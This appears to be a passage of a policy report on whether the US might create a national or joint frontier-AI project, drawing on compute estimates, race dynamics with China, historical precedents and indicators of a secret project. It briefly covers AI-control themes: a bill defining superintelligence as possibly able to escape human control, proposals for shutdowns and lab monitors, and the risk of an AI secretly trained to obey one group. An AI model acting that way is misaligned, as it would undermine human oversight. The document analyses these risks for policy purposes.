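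As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's American sales, equivalent to 27 million H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023. They estimated that a 100-day run on all of them would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. At the 40% speed from the first method, the total falls to about 1.9 × 10²⁹, close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027. The headline figure is roughly 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and at least 2,000 times that used for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

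The estimate assumes that a project would have political support and ample money, and that Nvidia could deliver the chips. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could disrupt that supply, and the same war might persuade Washington to start a project. Berg and Ho admit that the smaller trial runs developers need before each big increase in scale could take longer than buying the chips.

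*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital-spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. That is about as much as an Apollo-scale project would spend in three years ($732 billion).

Some of this spending is abroad or has nothing to do with AI. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment inside the United States at just under $600 billion for 2026. By Berg and Ho's formula, with the 30% improvement in chips, $600 billion could buy about 9.5 × 10²⁸ operations in one year, roughly four-fifths of what an Apollo-scale project would have bought in three. This is an upper limit, because rival companies own the machines and use many of them to serve customers. But there is currently no shortage of money for a national project to solve.

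It could appear if investors lost patience. Oracle and the same four companies made $556.9 billion in capital investments from January to September 2026, while their businesses generated $542.9 billion in cash, according to a Reuters analysis reported in the Financial Express article *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. This was the first time since 2011 that their investment had exceeded the cash they generated. In a market crash, $122 billion to $244 billion a year from the government could keep construction going. In ordinary conditions, it might do little except raise chip prices. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity, and government money would not have sped up those deliveries.

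### What only a government can add

A government could increase scale most by pooling the computing that companies already have. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much computing as it has alone and bring progress forward by about a year. Antitrust law makes it hard for rival companies to do this themselves. The gain would be temporary. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record would grow four- to fivefold in 14 to 16 months.

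Government authority would also help more than money in securing electricity. Berg and Ho calculate that the full cluster would draw 7.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's average of 5.7. Gas plants with enough capacity might cost only $8 billion, but power stations larger than three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. To speed construction, the government could prioritize the project's turbine orders and waive environmental rules. Berg and Ho also suggest taking electricity from existing power stations under the Defense Production Act. The act no longer allows requisition, so officials would have to rely on its priority and allocation powers, which courts have not tested on this scale.

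Governments can also protect a laboratory better than the laboratory can on its own. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. Intelligence agencies know which spies are active, and they can vet staff in ways a private employer can't.

Only merging developers' computing resources requires a single project. Officials could speed up permits and provide security for four or five developers if they had enough staff. Advocates of a single project therefore have to show that combining the developers is valuable in itself.

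### Security and the domestic race

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the strongest version of the security argument for a single project. It states that all American frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party. If that is true, every competing laboratory gives China another chance to steal an advanced model. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection.

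Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project would be a more valuable target, so rivals would attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Despite strict secrecy, the Manhattan Project leaked to Moscow for years. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that putting development in one place makes it easier for a rival to destroy with a single military attack. Security is a good reason for the government to work much more closely with developers, but a weaker reason to merge them.

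Domestic competition is a better argument for a single project. Developers that fear each other have a reason to skimp on safety, and a single project would remove that fear. It might also gain a longer lead over China, and could use the extra time to test a dangerous model before building the next. The companies' employees made the same point in their open letter of July 2026. Antitrust law also makes it risky for the companies to slow down together.

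A law that slowed every developer equally would also help, without a merger. Forethought adds that competition is useful because companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. It also doubts that a project founded to beat China would use its lead to pause. NASA kept its contractor after the fatal Apollo fire to avoid missing its deadline, which gives some support to that doubt.

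### The race with China

Most supporters of a national project believe that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument. They argue that if China also expects the advantage to be decisive, an American project threatens its survival and gives it reason to sabotage or attack the project. If China can steal the research, it keeps pace and the project gains little, and if it can't, it has even more reason to attack.

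Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not try to stop a US project. China might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. Washington might hide the project, but its use of chips, electricity and researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might think it could win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time for safety.

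Rendall and colleagues doubt that either side would start a preventive war, because superintelligence is still theoretical, officials tend to dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless data centres. That could change if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Officials' scepticism also weakens the case for a national project, because a government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction has no reason to spend 0.8% of its income on a race for it.

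Beijing drafted its export controls partly in response to a single American model, Mythos. An American project publicly aimed at beating China would presumably provoke a stronger response.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, both states score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back scores 10p on average and racing scores 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one-ninth, which requires only slight trust.

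The conclusion depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone. If the score for that outcome rises from 2 to 9, a state must be more than 50% sure that the other side will hold back before it does the same. At 10 or more, racing is best whatever the other side does. The disagreement is therefore about whether a country could win such a race and keep control of what it built. Aschenbrenner's side thinks it could. Katzke and Futerman think a rise in ability fast enough to be militarily decisive would leave too little time to develop ways to control the system. If AI's military value instead grows gradually, other countries can keep up, and both the case for racing and the fear of a preventive attack weaken.

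### Who would control it

Forethought worries most about concentration of power. A single project would have the most capable AI, no domestic competitor, and the close backing of one government. A small group that controlled the project could use its AI to seize power, and few outside experts would be able to notice if someone had secretly trained the AI to obey a particular person or group. The public would also get less use of advanced AI, because a monopoly has little reason to sell its best models cheaply. Forethought concludes that a single Western project would probably be harmful on balance, but it considers the question very uncertain.

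Designers can write limits into the project, such as Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board or a right for many companies to sell services based on its models, but these would be policies that a government can change. Competition constrains a company even when officials would rather it didn't. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a small example, because the Pentagon could turn to other developers and Anthropic could keep selling to other customers. Researchers in a single national project who objected to an order would have no rival American laboratory to join, and officials would have no competing model to check the project's claims against.

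Supporters can answer that leaving development to several private companies also concentrates power, in the hands of a few unelected executives. Forethought's later plan for an Intelsat-style project is partly meant to address both worries, with a single project whose most important decisions other democracies could veto. Forethought tentatively judges that plan better than regulated private development, although the 2024 analysis concluded that a single Western project would probably be worse than several. The two views are compatible if the foreign vetoes would hold in a crisis, which cannot be tested in advance.

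People who expect centralization to happen anyway argue for designing a good version early. Forethought agrees that good designs are useful but doesn't think centralization is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two developers. Governments can meet their security needs through contracts and partnerships, as they do with arms makers.

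Other proposals stop short of a full merger. Forethought suggests a central body that would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies to adapt and sell. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* would leave even the most dangerous research with companies, provided they had security clearance, and would apply disclosure rules to every developer under American jurisdiction. Forethought's design would take away the stage in which OpenAI and Anthropic have invested most heavily, so they would probably resist it almost as hard as a full merger. The clearance design would require much less of them, but it would leave them racing each other.

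## What has triggered state involvement

No government has set up the single project that these writers propose or fear, so the evidence about what might lead to one comes from smaller steps in AI and from older programmes that went further. The table gives the time from when the first signal reached officials to when they committed money, issued an order or announced a policy.

| Case | First signal | Kind of trigger | Time to commitment | Money | Form reached |
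|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Physicists' call to the Navy, March 1939 | Technical estimate, rival, then war | 34 months | $2.2 billion | State-run project |
| Apollo | Sputnik, October 1957 | Rival's public success | 44 months | $25.8 billion | State-run project |
| Commercial cargo | Loss of Columbia, February 2003 | Accident | 42 months | $716 million, then $3.5 billion in orders | Joint funding, then purchase |
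| Genesis Mission | Rivalry with China, by 2024 | Rival | Over 10 months | $434 million in first-year awards, mostly not new | Joint funding |
| South Korea's models | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Foreign advance | 4 weeks for chips, about 7 months for models | About $390 million | Joint funding |
| Intel | Trump's attack on its chief executive, August 2025 | Company in trouble | Days | $8.9 billion, already promised | Part ownership |
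| Pentagon and Anthropic | Talks over terms, autumn 2025 | Military dependence | 3 to 5 months | Contract of up to $200 million | Purchase, then a failed attempt at direction |
| Mythos | Announcement, April 2026 | Dangerous ability | 56 days | None new | Testing access |
| Fable 5 | Amazon's report, June 2026 | Dangerous ability | 3 days after release | None | Direction, for 18 days |
| DeepSeek's state investor | R1, January 2025 | Company's need for capital | 17 months | Not published | Part ownership |
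| China's draft export rules | Mythos, April 2026 | Dangerous ability, loss of technology | 6 months | None | Direction of exports |
| Agent break-ins | Disclosures from July 2026 | Accident, election | About 10 weeks | None | None new |

### Money and powers already in place

Officials moved fastest when they already had the money or legal power they needed. The Commerce Department could act against Fable 5 within three days because it had an export law from 2018. The money for Intel came from grants the government had already promised. The atomic bomb, Apollo and commercial cargo each took about three years or more, and each needed a new budget. Even in those cases, the final decision came quickly once an agency was ready to do the work. Roosevelt approved the bomb project six months after Bush received the British estimate, and Kennedy chose the Moon six weeks after Gagarin's flight.

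The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that problems, proposals and politics develop separately, and that a new policy gets a chance when they come together in a brief "policy window", for example after a crisis or an election. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews this theory and its later critics. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that experts may have to prepare a solution before anyone asks for it, because attention often moves to another problem before officials can consider the options from scratch. For example, NASA studied a Moon landing in 1959, and nobody could have done those studies in the six weeks after Gagarin's flight.

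The most important trigger for the atomic bomb project was a concrete estimate. Levin and Maas argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) that AI research could reach a similar point. Once researchers can see a clear path to AGI, an effort like the Manhattan Project could greatly shorten the time needed to build it, and states that notice this may suddenly turn away from openness and cooperation. The argument depends on public money making a large difference, as it did for fission. But AI companies already spend heavily, and Berg and Ho estimate that pooling their computing would gain only about a year. That year would matter a great deal to a government only if it believed AI was about to improve very quickly.

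The Manhattan Project and Apollo, both state-run, had a feared rival, but so did the Genesis Mission and South Korea's programme, which stayed small. The difference is probably that no private company would have paid for the work in 1942 or 1961.

Each step also involved an official with authority and a reason to use it, such as Bush in 1941 or Lutnick in 2026. This is the weakest of the recurring patterns, because every decision has someone who made it. Cases where an official wants to act but lacks the means are more informative. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's AI task force, told senators that when something is both an opportunity and a threat, it is better to try to take charge of it, according to 444.hu's *Trump az amerikai hírszerzés vezetőjét nevezte ki AI-cárnak* (2026). His task force still cannot penalize a company that breaks the September accord.

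### Public shocks, secret advice and reluctant companies

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a shock that draws wide attention to a problem. Under Thomas Birkland's standard definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must do harm, or suggest future harm, to a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at virtually the same time.

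Sputnik mostly fits the theory. The British report on the atomic bomb doesn't, because it was secret, and neither does the first telephone call to the Navy. The theory therefore explains NASA quite well but explains little about the Manhattan Project. Secret advice can work faster than public alarm because only a few people need convincing. But if those people ignore it, as the Navy did in 1939, outsiders don't know enough to object.

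Mythos fell between the two, because Anthropic kept it private for a while before announcing it. Officials may well learn of the next jump in a private briefing. In that case, a handful of people would decide what to do, using the money and laws they already had.

Companies' willingness to cooperate has affected the form of state involvement about as much as the trigger has. NASA paid SpaceX, which wanted the work, and Groves covered the costs of DuPont, which agreed reluctantly. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government responded with threats and a ban. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted customers without a formal order, under what Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes as pressure from the administration. The pattern doesn't always hold, since Anthropic was cooperating by June and still received the Fable 5 directive.

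### Washington's four triggers since June

The June 2026 essay in The Cairo Review predicts that Washington will deepen its control of AI developers in stages. In the first, officials get information about models. In the second, they attach conditions to the models' training and release. In the third, developers do classified work in secure facilities and get priority access to chips and power. The essay names four triggers that could move Washington to the third stage or beyond. Events since June have tested all four to some extent.

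One trigger in the essay is a model with a dangerous ability, meaning one that crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, automated research or strategic planning, especially if its developer thinks a general release would be unsafe. Mythos crossed that threshold for hacking. This led to testing access and then to government direction over who could use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but not to new public money.

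Two later cases suggest that the government's response depends on the kind of ability involved. AI companies made discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that protects secret messages. CNA reports that at the 3 December meeting on the accord, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In November, METR's finding that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's research raised fears that AI would soon build its own successors. Legislators were the first to respond. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories, and a revised FRONTIER Act that treats self-improving AI as a separate category of catastrophic risk. No federal agency has announced a comparable step. Hacking probably drew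 a faster response because officials already knew the harm it can do.

**Loss of visibility** occurs when officials learn too late about a training run, a capability jump or a release, or can't evaluate it independently. This has happened repeatedly, most clearly with Anthropic's unreleased models and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Officials have so far responded by requesting access for testing. The NSA, for example, wants to see "all the models". Officials can't react until they find out, and by then the company can usually say that nothing terrible happened.

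The essay also predicted that the Fable 5 dispute would strengthen the case for a formal review process and mandatory reporting. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, and the MONITOR Act would set up a formal review process. The argument has gained strength as predicted, but Congress hasn't yet changed the law.

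**Military dependence.** The essay predicts that a state relying on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting or logistics will demand assured access and the right to override the supplier. The Pentagon had already made that demand of Anthropic. It began as a customer, then tried and failed to direct the company. Trump's June memorandum then made the demand policy for all suppliers. The Pentagon also signed agreements with seven other companies, so it depends less on any one supplier and has little reason to build its own frontier model.

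**A geopolitical shock** would be a Chinese breakthrough, a large loophole in the controls on computing abroad, or evidence that a rival had integrated frontier models into its military or intelligence systems in a way that threatened the American advantage. Nothing since June clearly qualifies. Lawfare disputes the idea that China is racing without constraints while Americans debate, noting that more than 700 Chinese models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. In November Trump and Xi agreed that AI needed safeguards, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

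In AI, a rival's progress has so far led to joint funding in Washington and Seoul. Smaller states also worry about depending on foreign suppliers, and Abu Dhabi responded by setting up a state-run institute. A rival has helped to produce a huge state-run project only in 1942, with the Manhattan Project, and in 1961, with Apollo. The Americans overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb, so a false alarm about China might trigger state involvement as effectively as a true one.

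### Accidents, requests for help and public pressure

The Columbia accident led to joint funding because it left NASA without its own way of reaching the space station. The government lost nothing in the agent break-ins, which led only to a pledge.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the AI race, gives a reason to doubt that such warnings will have much effect. In simplified form, V is the value of winning the race, S is the value of coming second, and D is the harm from a disaster that would hit both sides equally. The gain from winning rather than coming second is (V − D) − (S − D) = V − S. A frightening accident raises everyone's estimate of D, but D cancels out, so the pressure to race stays the same. If a country thinks its own project is more likely to end well than its rival's, the accident may even make it hurry. Trump's reply to the calls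 for a slowdown, "whoever wins AI wins", fits the model. But the conclusion assumes winner-takes-all stakes and unchanged rules. The model allows that a severe enough accident could lead governments to make developers pay for the harm, which would change the incentives.

Accidents have changed policy elsewhere. DeLeo and colleagues cite the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. They also cite school shootings, which win attention but seldom new laws, because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) likewise found that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a disaster. Research since then suggests that opportunities for policy change open more often after several similar events than after one. That gives some reason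 to think the break-ins could be the first of several events that create such an opportunity, particularly if a later one hurts many people in one place.

Governments have become part owners of companies in trouble, as with General Motors in 2009 and Intel in 2025. DeepSeek was healthy but needed capital, and a state fund bought a stake with voting rights. Requests from companies that didn't need rescuing have achieved much less. OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake has not led to an agreement, and Amodei's September request for help with pacing was followed by a voluntary accord. A fall in the stock market that left a frontier developer short of money could therefore lead to a government stake even without a capability jump.

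Public pressure helped create NASA after Sputnik. In 2026 it has produced the accord and improved the prospects of the bills in Congress, but it has not led to a new form of involvement. Signé cites Schiff (2024), who found that public attention to AI on social media influences what Congress attends to only when people discuss AI's economic effects, not its ethics. If that still holds, Congress would move towards a wealth fund out of fear of job losses more readily than towards testing out of fear of losing control of AI. The accord is some evidence against this, since it was a response to safety worries five weeks before an election.

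Later versions of Kingdon's theory separate the window in which an issue reaches the agenda from the one in which a government adopts a policy, when the outcome depends on vetoes and how many seats each party holds. The AI bills have reached the agenda, but they still need some Republican votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and many more in both chambers to override a veto.

### Triggers written down in advance

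Developers were the first to try to define triggers in advance, in safety frameworks that tie stronger precautions to specified capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets such thresholds for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic has published successive versions of its policy, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) dates version 3.0 to February 2026.

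These thresholds bind only the company that wrote them, and no government has promised to act when a model crosses one. The Cairo Review essay argues that they still bring state control closer, because a company that calls its own model too dangerous for general release has accepted the main argument for it. Anthropic's case partly supports this. Its warning about Mythos led to a White House meeting within ten days, but no similar meeting has been reported since METR concluded that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for accelerated research.

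The government's own threshold, the NSA's secret score for covered frontier models, leads only to a voluntary 30-day period of access.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model without taking part in the programme. Developers that broke these rules would be fined at least $1 million a day. The programme would also have to draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise".

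The bill defines superintelligence by three abilities that a system must have or easily gain:

- It works on its own for long stretches towards broad goals.
- It matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks.
- It may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

The clause would require officials to prepare the option of nationalizing a company, but wouldn't authorize anyone to do it. The preparation would be for "preventing or managing" superintelligence, so the aim could be to stop such a system rather than to build it first. The bill doesn't specify a test for "seems likely" or who decides whether it is met. An energy secretary who believed OpenAI's April 2026 statement that superintelligence was approaching could have started preparing at once. The computing threshold is a bigger weakness, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it.

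Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, appears to adopt the same programme. According to the Cairo Review, her draft repeats the phrase about nationalization. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) confirms that the draft directs the Energy Department to study nationalizing AI laboratories. It objects that the draft provides no money and would put model weights at risk. Hackers broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. The section-by-section summary from Blackburn's office describes the testing programme but leaves out nationalization.

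A source told Axios that Blackburn had worked on the draft with the White House (*Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*, 2026). That doesn't show that the White House wanted the clause, and Trump told TIME in September that he would not nationalize the laboratories. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Still, two Republicans and a Democrat have endorsed the idea that the state should have a plan ready, which Cairney and Zahariadis think a short window requires.

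### What a dozen cases can't settle

The atomic bomb and Apollo are famous because governments built them, so they are weak evidence of how often a capability jump leads to a state project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that analysts have compared AI to more than fifty things, including electricity, and that the nuclear comparison has become the dominant one. The electricity industry consisted mostly of private companies under public regulation. In the 1970s, when biologists learned to move genes between species, the American government wrote safety rules for the research it funded and left the industry to private firms.

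Several jumps in AI capability have passed without a state-run project, including ChatGPT, the first reasoning models and the steep fall in pretraining loss in 2026. This fits Cairney and Zahariadis's account, in which most windows for major change close before anyone uses them. But the record is short. If each jump had a one-in-four chance of leading to a state-run project, ten in a row would still pass without one about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). The chance of such a project probably also rises as models become more capable.

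We can't separate the causes using these cases either. An estimate, a rival, an able official and a ready instrument can each be present or absent, giving 16 possible combinations, more than the table has rows. The times also depend on which event we count from. Counting from the British report instead of the call to the Navy reduces the time for the bomb from 34 months to six, and counting from Gagarin's flight reduces Apollo's from 44 months to six weeks. The shorter times are more useful for estimating how quickly a prepared government can move, and the longer ones for estimating how long a government can ignore a warning.

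## Signs that a joint project is beginning

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign scientific journals. He had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit, so he knew roughly what the journals should have contained. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume Soviet research and build one. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

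Flyorov was right, but the missing papers were weaker evidence than they seem in hindsight. American journals began voluntarily holding back fission papers in 1940, when the government had barely started to pay for uranium research, so a reader who drew Flyorov's conclusion that summer would have been about a year and a half early. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, points out that Americans also had another reason to ignore Soviet nuclear research, because the Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler in 1939.

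Soviet intelligence learned of large British and American nuclear efforts shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, so Stalin's government did not have to rely on the journals. An outsider looking for a joint AI project, in which a government and private developers build frontier models together, has to rely on public evidence, as Flyorov did. The signs to look for involve money, people, sites, rights over models, and secrecy.

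### Money

The clearest financial sign would be billions of dollars of public money for computers reserved for training one model. This spending would normally appear in a budget request, a spending bill or the annual defence bill, though Congress has hidden money for secret projects before, as it did for the atomic bomb in 1944. Large spending on computers may not mean a joint project is beginning, because agencies also need computers to run the models they buy, and the two kinds of cluster look much alike in a budget table.

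Congress has not approved a joint project. The defence bill for 2027 was still pending at the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to use the bill to restrict chip sales to China, but mentions no proposal for a national AI project.

Some of the money has moved from companies to the government. In October iXBT's *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026) reported that the three companies would put more than $1 billion into Genesis, while the federal budget was expected to provide $100 million. Headlines like that could easily be mistaken for signs of a joint project. National Compute, a start-up that pools computing capacity from several providers, also planned to give the programme $100 million in computing credits. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100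 de milioane de dolari*, citing Politico, reports that the company wants two gigawatts of capacity by 2030, enough for very large training runs. But it plans to rent that capacity to many users, and its co-founder Anjney Midha says there should be thousands more companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which is close to the opposite of a single project.

US approvals of chip sales to China are also evidence against a joint project. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, almost nine times as many as the planned Solstice supercomputer will have. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 sales to China. Still, a government collecting chips for its own project would have had little reason to approve the sales.

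### People

One sign would be dozens of senior researchers leaving competing AI companies within a few months, with no new employer on their public profiles. Colleagues would notice quickly, and the disappearance of well-known scientists is harder to hide than spending. In 1943, physicists left their universities for Los Alamos and gave a post-office box in Santa Fe as their address. A rich start-up hiring in secret could produce the same pattern, but it would have to announce itself eventually, if only to find customers.

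There is no public evidence of such a departure. Smaller movements are common and easy to explain. For example, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched the US Tech Force, a two-year programme that partners with companies including OpenAI and Meta to bring teams of software engineers into government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The agencies OPM lists include the tax service and the one that runs Medicare, which need better software more than they need a frontier model.

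People also move from government to the companies. On 2 November OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, a former army secretary, to advise it on national security (*OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role*, The Straits Times, 2026). Such hires are weak evidence of a joint project, since any company that wanted military customers might make them. Security clearances are weak evidence too, since the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and later blacklisted it.

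Trump's choice of a spy chief to run AI policy looks like a stronger sign of a joint project, but the job of Jay Clayton's task force is to write a report, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, described a regulator's job when he said in October that officials should be able to check companies' safety claims and pursue enforcement (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

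### Sites and the June deadlines

A large secure data centre needs land, a grid connection and thousands of construction workers, so outsiders could find it through building permits, utility filings, satellite images or advertisements for electricians with security clearances. A site on federal land is weak evidence of a joint project by itself. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres that private companies would build, including Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project separated uranium. The sites' spare land and power lines are enough to explain the choice.

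Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered officials to prepare several things that a joint project would need.

| Provision | Deadline | Public outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|
| A roadmap for secure computing, including new high-security AI facilities | 3 September | No published roadmap |
| A test range for national security uses of AI | No date of its own; the roadmap should include it | No announced range |
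| Security partnerships with willing AI companies | 3 October | Unclear |
| A reserve of outside AI experts | 3 October | Unclear |

The roadmap is meant to give every security agency "adequate access" to advanced computing. That wording fits running purchased models, though the same buildings could house a training run. The roadmap's absence doesn't prove that officials missed the deadline, because they may have finished it and classified it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex by the same date, which could include a secret project.

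In mid-October Trump announced a "super range" in Montana, but it is probably not the AI test range. bdnews24's *Trump says advanced defence test range to be located in Montana* (2026) reports that he announced it at a campaign event and that it is for autonomous weapons, space systems, electronic warfare and hypersonic weapons. A range for testing AI models would need computers more than open land.

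Under the partnerships, agencies may share intelligence about threats, vet a company's staff, stage joint mock attacks and help protect data centres. They may also do security research that companies cannot do alone. One aim is to stop distillation, in which a rival trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The White House memorandum compares some of this help to what arms makers already receive, so all of the partnerships could exist without a joint project.

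ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the CIA has opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships, which has dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX, and that the NSA expects a new AI centre to be fully working by January 2027. Both are weak evidence of a joint project, because the CIA's office is a contact point for industry and the NSA's centre is part of a general reorganization.

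The reserve of experts would be the most informative of the four if it had members. A government planning a joint project would want a list of vetted researchers to call on, although it would want the same list to respond to a major cyberattack. The memorandum only requires officials to "initiate efforts" to establish the reserve, which they could do without recruiting anyone.

Other parts of the memorandum are evidence against a single project. It criticizes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders agencies to bring in models from several companies. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) attributes the memorandum to a growing view in the White House that agencies were adopting AI too slowly, a concern about using AI rather than developing it. But one clause lets agencies develop AI themselves where security or the mission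 rules out a commercial product, which would cover a classified model at a weapons laboratory.

### Rights over models

A joint project would probably give the government a lasting right to approve releases, to have exclusive use of a model, or to decide what the developer trains. Outsiders might infer such rights from unexplained release delays. They might also learn of them from Anthropic's disclosures, because as a listed company it must tell shareholders about agreements that materially affect its business, though securities rules allow it to leave out classified information.

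Government control over who can use a model may be regulation rather than a sign of a joint project, just as governments approve new aircraft without building them. In the summer of 2026, officials decided who could use some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but they did so to limit hacking, and both companies' models later reached the public. The testing framework that followed is voluntary, and none of the milestones CNA lists for the September accord gives officials a say over releases.

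The government has also influenced who runs a company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after a personal scandal. Lau and colleagues report that the board had said it did not intend to bring him back, then reinstated him within days after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Officials running a national project would care who led the main supplier of AI chips. But Trump's closeness to Huang and Nvidia's loss of about $1 trillion in market value could explain the pressure without a project.

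### Secrecy

Flyorov's sign, a halt in published papers, is harder to use now because leading AI companies stopped publishing most of their training methods years ago to protect them from competitors. The absence of an expected model release is also ambiguous, since a company may hold a model back for safety, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

A Semafor columnist disputes critics' suspicion that the White House's secret testing framework hides something, arguing that "there isn't a ball to hide yet" because officials are still working out how to test these models. Changes in terminology can also mislead. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, an executive order in late September told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Anyone counting federal documents that contain the old term would see the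 number drop sharply that autumn, and might conclude that the subject had become secret.

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic became more open by publishing their records of pretraining loss. A wartime-style project would probably have stopped both.

### How much a sign should change an estimate

Suppose again that an analyst puts the chance of a joint project at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. She then learns of a new high-security data centre, which she judges three times as likely with a project as without one. Her odds become 3 to 19, and her estimate rises to about 14%.

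Multiplying the odds by three for each sign is correct only if the signs arise independently, in which case three signs would bring her odds to 27 to 19, or about 59%. Suppose instead that a frightening new model causes all three, by leading officials to guard data centres, send testers into companies and limit who can use the model. Say there is a 90% chance of such a scare if a project exists and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If the signs depend only on the scare, the most she can learn from them is that a scare has happened. That multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, however many signs she finds, so her estimate stays at about 14%.

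The scare in 2026 was public, so an analyst who had already taken Mythos into account should have given very little weight to the limits on customers and the secret tests that followed it. Stalin's officials had better grounds for combining their evidence, because a spy's reports from inside a project did not depend on what American journal editors chose to print.

The absence of expected signs is also evidence. Suppose that 60% of real projects would by now have produced either a large budget item or a group of researchers leaving together, and that neither would happen without a project. Seeing neither multiplies the odds of a project by 0.4, so odds of 3 to 19 fall to 1.2 to 19, and the probability drops from about 14% to about 6%. These inputs are invented, but an analyst who counts only the signs that appear will overestimate the probability of a project.

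### Which signs matter most

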